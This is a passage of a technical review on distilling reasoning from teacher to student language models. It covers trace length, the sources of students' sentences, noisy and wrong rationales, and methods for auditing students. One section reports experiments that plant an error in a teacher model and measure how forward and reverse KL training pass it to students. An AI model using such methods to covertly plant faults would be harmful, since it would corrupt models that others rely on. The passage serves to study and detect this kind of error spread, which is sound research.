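- It used greedy decoding. The makers of the distilled models recommend a temperature of 0.6 to prevent endless repetition, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues note, and a student stuck in a loop writes many tokens for reasons unrelated to difficulty.
- It counted only the reasoning trace for R1 and the students, but the whole reply for the counterparts.
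- It describes the counterparts as the students before distillation. At least the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen students began as base models instead, so the comparison is between two kinds of training, not before and after.
- All six students come from one teacher and one training set.

The time people take is also an indirect standard, because a problem that is slow for people may be easy for a model. Critics of the original finding argued that trace length may reflect a display of reasoning rather than computation, and de Varda and colleagues replied that trace length follows known sources of difficulty. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) later varied the reasoning effort setting of two OpenAI models and found that the match with human times did not change. The match therefore seems to depend on how a model divides its effort among problems rather than on how much effort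 it is allowed.

### Where does each sentence come from?

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, traced the sentences that distilled students write on new problems. They had each student answer questions from AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, then fed its replies to three models: the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled student. For each model, the probability of a sentence is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities:

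p(sentence) = exp(average of log p over its tokens)

A sentence of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. Unlike a plain product, this measure does not automatically penalize long sentences.

If all three probabilities lie within 0.1 of each other, the sentence is shared. Otherwise, a second threshold, between 0.1 and 0.2 depending on the model and test, determines whether it came mainly from the teacher or the original student. If neither was clearly more likely to write it, the sentence is boosted, meaning both could have written it and distillation changed its probability, usually upward. The example below uses invented probabilities and a second threshold of 0.15.

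| Sentence | Teacher | Original student | Distilled student | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So 11 × 15 = 165. | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 | shared |
| First, let me restate what the question asks. | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.60 | teacher |
| Wait, she already has 16. | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | boosted |
| Thus, we conclude as follows. | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | student |

On average, over 70% of the sentences were teacher or boosted sentences. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start, where the students analyzed the question and planned their approach. Shared sentences mostly carried out steps such as calculations, while boosted ones more often checked the work or changed direction. So the students kept writing like their teacher on problems they hadn't trained on, and training also made them more likely to do things they could already do.

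The labels follow the real teacher to some extent. When the team replaced R1 with gpt-oss-120B, which had not taught the student, sentences labeled as the teacher's became the rarest type. But a sentence with that label does not always express a new idea. In the 7-billion-parameter student, nearly everything after about 4,000 tokens was labeled as the teacher's, apparently because the original model could not handle longer texts, so even ordinary sentences may have received the label.

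For the two smaller students, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. For a larger student trained on only 800 examples, this held mainly early in the reply. Boosted sentences were more common in the smaller students' wrong answers, so strengthening an old habit does not always help. These are correlations, so an easier problem could explain both a correct answer and text to which the teacher assigns high probability.

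Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the idea by training. When they had several traces for a problem, they kept the one with the most sentences that the teacher favored more than the student did. This raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 points over random choice in four main comparisons. In the one case where they also tried choosing the longest trace, accuracy was 56.2% with random choice, 57.9% with the longest trace, and 58.7% with their method, so most of the gain there could come from length.

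A student could write like its teacher but use the text differently. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) examines attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A few sentences in a trace receive much more attention from later text than others. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on traces from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, had both models read 128 of the teacher's traces, and ranked the sentences by the attention each model gave them. Fine-tuning raised the rank correlation between the two models from 0.70 to 0.78 on mathematics and from 0.67 to 0.71 on general questions, so most of the agreement existed before training. Because both models were reading the teacher's text, the result doesn't show whether the student uses its own sentences in the same way.

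### Learned reasoning or learned form?

A distilled student improved from 37% to 80% on logic puzzles when it wrote a rationale, while the instruction-tuned model gained almost nothing from its own rationales. This is hard to explain if the students learned only the form of R1's rationales. Together with the results of replacing rationales, it suggests that distilled students use the text they write to work out their answers.

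The computation students do with a rationale may be less new than it looks, since the original student could have written many of the sentences. A rationale can also contribute to the answer yet omit the cue that decided it. The results on effort suggest that students learn the form of a rationale, but the study's decoding method and choice of comparisons make this evidence weaker than its conclusions imply.

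No study here trains the same base model by distillation and by RL on the same problems and then runs all three tests. Fu and colleagues come closest, since they trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Base by distillation and another with GRPO on the same dataset. Measuring how the two copies divide their effort would help show whether RL can teach a model to use its rationale, which imitation apparently did not.

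## Which of the teacher's errors reach the student?

A student that relies on its teacher's way of reasoning may also learn its teacher's mistakes. Some mistakes barely affect training, while the student makes others almost as often as the teacher does. How much a mistake affects the student depends on the kind of mistake and the training method.

The carpet problem, where the right answer is 149, can show four kinds of error.

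| Kind of error | Example | Does an answer filter remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local slip | 11 × 15 = 156, then 165 − 16 = 149 | no, because the answer is right |
| Error that spoils later steps | 2 × (11 + 15) = 52, then 52 − 16 = 36 | usually, because the answer is wrong |
| Wrong final answer | 11 × 15 = 165, then 165 − 16 = 159 | yes |
| Systematic habit | every rationale opens with "the answer is 149" | only if the habit changes the answer |

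These kinds overlap. An error that spoils the later steps usually leads to a wrong answer, and the filter misses it only if the rationale gets the right answer by luck. Wrong answers are common enough to make a filter useful. In the training data that a teacher wrote for *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (2026), 5.0% of the final answers were wrong on GSM8K and 11.7% on AQUA, a set of algebra questions. The habit in the last row is the one Lee and colleagues found in hinted rationales, all of which had passed an answer filter.

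### Slips and spreading errors

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, compared isolated errors with errors that spread to later steps. They had a program solve arithmetic problems and record every change in its variables, such as a new digit or a carry. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small open model, on 20,000 of these traces after adding errors in one of two ways. Static noise changes digits after the program has finished, so later steps stay the same. Dynamic noise changes a number while the program is running, so every later step that uses the number is wrong too.

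The student learned addition perfectly even when static noise corrupted 70% of the digits in every trace, and it failed only at 90%. Students in other experiments similarly tolerated randomized digits. A student trained on answers alone was far less robust, and its accuracy fell in proportion to the share of corrupted examples.

Dynamic noise did more damage. When it affected more than half of the new numbers, the student failed at every task. When it affected more than 30% of them, the student could not reliably learn to divide by two, which it needed to find the median of a list of even length.

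The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a single dynamic error can make many steps wrong. If each step has a 10% chance of error and errors stay local, the tenth step is right 90% of the time. If each step builds on the one before, the tenth is right only when all ten steps are free of errors, which happens 35% of the time. With a 50% chance of error at each step, the 35% falls to 0.1%.

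Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the student predicts each step from several earlier ones, so sound steps can outweigh a wrong one. An error that spreads to later steps (dynamic noise) leaves few sound ones. Their results fit this explanation, but dynamic noise also made some traces much longer, which may have caused part of the damage.

They also deleted lines from the traces and found that, for addition, an easy task, rationales with unpredictable gaps were worse than no rationales. Accuracy fell to 60% when each line in every trace had a 75% chance of deletion, but was 91% when they deleted every line and left only the answer.

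Havrilla and Iyer conclude that developers should remove rationales with errors that spread to later steps, but can often keep those with local slips. They expect large models' rationales to contain more local slips than spreading errors, because these models tend to know the general method and get details wrong. If so, an answer filter removes roughly the right rationales, at least for problems with a known answer. Their evidence comes from one small model and a few arithmetic tasks.

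### What wrong answers can still teach

*Shape of Thought* tested rationales that an answer filter would discard. Gemma-2-27B-IT wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and where possible the team kept one with a correct final answer and one with a wrong final answer. The team then trained smaller students on the correct-answer solutions, the wrong-answer solutions, or human-written ones. The tasks included MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and Countdown, in which the student must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. The Countdown dataset has no human-written solutions.

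| Student and test | Human-written | Model-written, wrong answers | Model-written, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH-500 | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH-500 | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | – | 21% | 38% |

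Training on rationales with wrong answers produced better scores than training on human-written ones wherever the team could compare them. On MATH-500, though, the lead was only two percentage points, or ten problems, and each score is the student's highest during training. Gemma-2-2B already scored 17% on that test without this training when its prompt included four worked examples.

On Countdown, students learned to solve some problems from rationales with wrong answers, though before training they could solve none without worked examples. But they learned about twice as much from correct rationales. A Countdown solution is an exact sequence of operations, so a wrong one shows the student a sequence that misses the target.

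The team offers two reasons why the wrong rationales helped. One is that a model's text is closer to what the student would write itself. To test this, the team had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human-written MATH solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no detail. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B from 30% to 37%, the larger student's best result. However, the untrained student's perplexity was only about 3% lower on the paraphrases than on the originals (3.873 against 3.996), a small change to explain a gain of seven points. Gemma-2-27B-IT may also have made the solutions clearer in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

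The other reason is that a rationale with a wrong answer can contain many sound steps. The team therefore had Gemma-2-27B-IT write solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct ones in different proportions. Gemma-2-2B's results on MATH-500 were as follows.

| Training rationales | Accuracy | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
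| Human-written | 17% | 0.86 |
| Model-written, correct answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| 25% flawed throughout | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% flawed throughout | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% flawed throughout | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% flawed throughout | 8% | 0.59 |

When rationales share the same style, sound reasoning matters a great deal. The paper emphasizes that the student tolerated a set in which 25% of the rationales were flawed, since it still did slightly better than with human-written ones. But those flawed rationales erased five of the six points that correct model-written text had gained. With only flawed rationales, the student scored 8%, below the 12% it had reached before training, when given no worked examples. All the model-written sets had nearly the same loss at the start, so they were about equally familiar to the student, and familiarity can't explain the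 fall from 23% with correct rationales to 8% with flawed ones.

Reading the rationales shows that the final answer is a poor guide to their quality. Of ten Gemma-2-27B-IT rationales with wrong answers, six had only minor problems, while four of ten with correct answers were fundamentally flawed.

One of the flawed rationales answers this question: in how many ways can a student choose a program of four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if English and at least one mathematics course are required? The rationale correctly counts three programs with both mathematics courses. It then counts "English, Algebra, and another math course" as three more and does the same for geometry, but it has already counted these programs. The total of nine is correct only because there happen to be three programs with algebra as the only mathematics course and three with geometry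 as the only one.

### When the error follows a rule

Students can average out random mistakes, but a consistent mistake gives them a pattern to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured this with models trained from scratch. Each mathematical problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was

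share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P over all possible wrong solutions]

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%, although smaller ones showed no preference for it. When all the errors of a given type came from one false rule, the same model gave the correct solution 48.8%, so it treated the rule and the truth almost alike. (The small shortfall below 50% comes from the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.)

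Models with up to 3 billion parameters also learned to predict which wrong solution a problem would have, if the data made this possible. That lowered the correct share from about 55% to about 43%. In one exception, a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution lost to the truth, 44.4% to 55.6%. Krestnikov has no full explanation for this.

These models had no teacher, so the results are only indirect evidence about distillation. They suggest that adding more data from one teacher won't correct for that teacher's habits, because every new example repeats them.

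### Planting an error in the teacher

In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades the student's attempts, so there is no teacher-written text to filter. The teacher's mistakes can reach the student only through the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next tokens. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a mistake in teachers from four model families and measured how much of it their students picked up.

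The task was to score eight products or reviews and return the scores as a list. The team fine-tuned each teacher on lists, about a fifth of which stopped after the seventh item, and the teachers then made this error in 19% to 22% of their samples. Each student trained on its own attempts for 42 steps of 128 prompts, with either forward or reverse KL, and made the error in at most one of 808 samples. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned students directly on the teacher's text.

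| Student | Teacher's error rate | Rise with reverse KL, in points | Rise with forward KL, in points | Student's rate after training on teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6% |
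| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0% |

Students trained on the teacher's text made the error about as often as the teacher did. Forward KL passed on most or all of the error, and reverse KL passed on almost none. The last column comes from a somewhat longer run with a different starting point. When the team matched the starting point, number of steps and learning rate for Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuning on the teacher's text still raised the error rate by 10.1 points.

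Other planted errors gave the same contrast. They included a repeated item in the middle of the list and, in database queries, a limit of two results instead of one. Sometimes the student learned to depart from the correct output but not to write what the teacher wrote instead. One teacher often added the same sentence after a query. With forward KL, its student kept writing after the query in 25.2% of samples, compared with 14.4% for the teacher, but never wrote that sentence.

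### Why reverse KL held the error back

At the decision after the seventh item, the model either closes the list or continues. Let q be the teacher's probability of closing it and p the student's. The log-odds of a probability, written logit p, is log [p / (1 − p)]. If the student's scores for the two options could move freely, its log-odds would change at these rates, per visit to the decision and per unit of learning rate:

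reverse KL: 2p(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

forward KL: 2(q − p)

For a teacher with q = 0.2 and a student with p = 0.0007, the log-odds are −1.39 and −7.26, so

reverse KL: 2 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 × 5.87 ≈ 0.008

forward KL: 2 × 0.1993 ≈ 0.4

The push under forward KL is almost 50 times as strong as under reverse KL. Reverse KL contains the factor p because it weights each option by the student's own probability, so a student that almost never closes the list early gets almost no training on whether to do so. Both rates are zero when the student's probability p equals the teacher's probability q, so both methods move the student toward the teacher's error rate, but at different speeds. For a student that already makes the error 10% of the time, the rates are similar, at 0.15 and 0.2.

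To test this explanation, the team scaled up the reverse-KL gradient to match the size of forward KL's, only at the decision after the seventh item and without changing the direction of any update. The Qwen3 student then made the error in 20% of samples and the Llama student in 24%, compared with almost none without the change. Tripling the gradient at that decision was enough to give Qwen3 an error rate of 7.2%.

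The opposite change supports the same explanation. When the team reduced the forward-KL gradient at this decision to the size of the reverse-KL gradient, the Qwen3 student's error rate fell by about half, and the Llama student never made the error.

### Delay, and ways around it

Reverse KL can delay an error without preventing it. When the team trained Qwen3-1.7B for 210 steps instead of 42, three of eight runs picked up the error and ended near the teacher's error rate. The other five made at most one error in 800 samples. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 runs and one of 24 Llama runs picked up the error. The rate formula predicts that no run would do so within 210 steps. It gives the right direction and end point but not the speed, probably because the model's parameters are shared across tokens, so training on other tokens also changes this decision.

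A student is much more likely to learn a teacher's error if it already makes that error occasionally. The team prepared Qwen3 students with different starting error rates and trained them for 42 steps with reverse KL. The error rate rose by only one percentage point when it started at 0.05%, but by 11.7 points when it started at 0.11%, or about one sample in 900. For Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold for a large rise was a starting rate between 0.09% and 0.33%.

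A student can also learn a rare decision from the teacher while learning a common one. One Qwen3 student often continued past the end of the list but never stopped early. Training with reverse KL corrected the overlong lists, but through that correction the student also learned to stop early in 9.0% of samples. Training with a teacher that lacked the planted error also corrected the overlong lists and caused no early stops.

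Some developers use a variant that pushes the student beyond the teacher by exaggerating how the teacher differs from the student's starting point. In most runs, this did not help rare errors reach the student, but it amplified any that already had. For a student that began with a 1.3% error rate, ordinary reverse KL raised the rate by 19.8 percentage points. The exaggerated version raised it by 48.1 points, so the student made the error far more often than its teacher.

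The delay disappeared in a mathematics run with an update budget about 57 times as large. The run lasted only 30 steps, but it used ten times the learning rate and eight times as many prompts per step. The student picked up phrases typical of its teacher regardless of how rarely it had used them before. These phrases were natural features of the teacher's writing and often used words the student already knew, so the comparison with a planted error is loose. Still, the 42-step results may be a poor guide to training with a larger budget.

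The same slowness should also hold back useful steps that the student almost never writes, though Li and colleagues tested only errors.

### Can the student mislead the teacher?

When the teacher grades the student's attempts, the student's errors can also affect the teacher. The teacher predicts text that continues the student's mistake, and that prediction becomes a training signal for the student.

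*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how often a teacher fails when it continues a student's wrong attempt. The teacher was Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the student was Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers took 85 wrong attempts by the student at problems the teacher usually solved, cut each attempt at several points, and had the teacher continue from each point 16 times. The teacher succeeded 82% of the time when it started from scratch and 29% of the time when it started about seven-eighths of the way through the student's attempt. The share of continuations that ended in the student's own wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%.

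*Knowing When to Teach* had also found that longer partial attempts lowered the teacher's success rate. Here, the researchers ran the same test on correct attempts, and the teacher succeeded at least 93% of the time wherever they cut the attempt off. The lower success rate was therefore due to errors in the attempts, not to length alone. About a third of all training tokens came at points from which the teacher reached the right answer less than 20% of the time.

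*SCOPE* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline with different models. When the teacher continued from the first 80% of a wrong attempt, it recovered only about 35% of the time, even on the attempts to which it assigned the highest probability. Its recovery rate on those was up to 19.4 percentage points higher than on the attempts to which it assigned the lowest. *SCOPE* therefore gives the teacher's guidance more weight when the teacher assigns the student's wrong attempt a high probability. A 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 55.2% with the full method, which also changes how the student learns from correct attempts, compared with 52.3% with ordinary on-policy distillation.

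The misled teacher could still point out mistakes in the student's text when asked to list them. In tests of the critique-guided method, a judge model that had the reference answer found that between 73% and 81% of the errors the teacher named were real. This rate did not drop at points where the teacher seldom recovered. The result is compatible with Qiu and Agarwal's finding that teachers missed most errors even with the solution in view, because a teacher can be right about most of the errors it names and still overlook many others.

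In the critique-guided method, the teacher sees the reference answer and writes a critique of each wrong attempt. The student keeps its text up to the last error named in the critique and uses the critique to rewrite the rest. The teacher also sees the critique when it grades the rewritten part, but the student trains without seeing it. When the teacher started three quarters of the way through the rewritten part, it succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 14% from the equivalent point in the original.

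Qwen3-1.7B averaged 54.7% on six mathematics tests with this method and 50.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation. When the student received only the reference answer and no critique, its average fell by 5.9 points, to below that of ordinary on-policy distillation. The researchers suspect that it learned to state answers without deriving them, which hinted rationales can also teach.

### What filtering, sampling and auditing catch

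An answer filter removes traces with wrong final answers, and with them most of the reasoning errors that caused those answers, but it also discards useful text. In *Hint Tuning*, only 421 of about 1,000 traces had correct answers, and the filter mostly removed long, exploratory traces on hard problems. A model trained on all the traces wrote more when problems were harder, while one trained on the filtered set wrote only slightly more.

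Developers often test a model with greedy decoding, which can miss intermittent errors that sampling would reveal. If a student closes a list early with probability 0.2 and continues with probability 0.8, greedy decoding continues every time and the error never appears. After forward-KL training, 99.7% of Qwen3-1.7B's greedy lists were valid, but 13.4% of its sampled lists stopped early. Greedy decoding did reveal some faulty lists with Llama and Olmo 3.

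Detecting a rare error takes many samples. Reverse KL spread an error in Qwen3 at a rate of only 0.11%. At that rate, a developer needs about 2,700 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. The samples must also come from situations where the error can occur, and whoever checks them must know what to look for.

Comparing the student with its teacher won't reveal an error that both make, so an audit needs a standard other than the teacher. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove that the comparison misses such errors in a simple mathematical model where the true answer depends on a factor the teacher cannot represent. As this factor becomes stronger, the student's distance from the truth grows, but its distance from the teacher does not change.

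Checking each reasoning step can find errors behind correct answers. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* did this for Qwen3-8B, which had been trained on DeepSeek-V3.2's rationales for US medical licensing exam questions. A judge model, Kimi-K2.6, read one step at a time and marked it as correct, wrong or uncertain. A clinical expert also checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them.

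| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Wrong steps, all questions | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong steps, where both students chose the right answer | 22.1% | 37.5% | – |
| Wrong steps, according to the clinical expert | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

(The error rates leave out uncertain steps.)

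The student made far more errors than its teacher, so copying can't explain them all. Training with a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, left the student with fewer wrong steps (41.1%) but a smaller gain in accuracy. The paper attributes the student's extra errors to its learning to write like an expert without having the knowledge to get each claim right. Gudibande and colleagues had similarly warned that a model may learn to guess when its training targets contain facts it doesn't know.

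The increase was smaller for larger students, at 6.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 7.8 for Qwen3-32B. Mistral-7B, which began with much lower accuracy and many more errors, wrote better steps after distillation. The measured error rates also depend on the judge. Every judge found more errors after distillation, but the increase ranged from 7.7 to 19.8 points, and two of the judges agreed only moderately on individual steps. An audit like this is therefore better for detecting whether training worsened a model's reasoning than for estimating what share of its steps is wrong.
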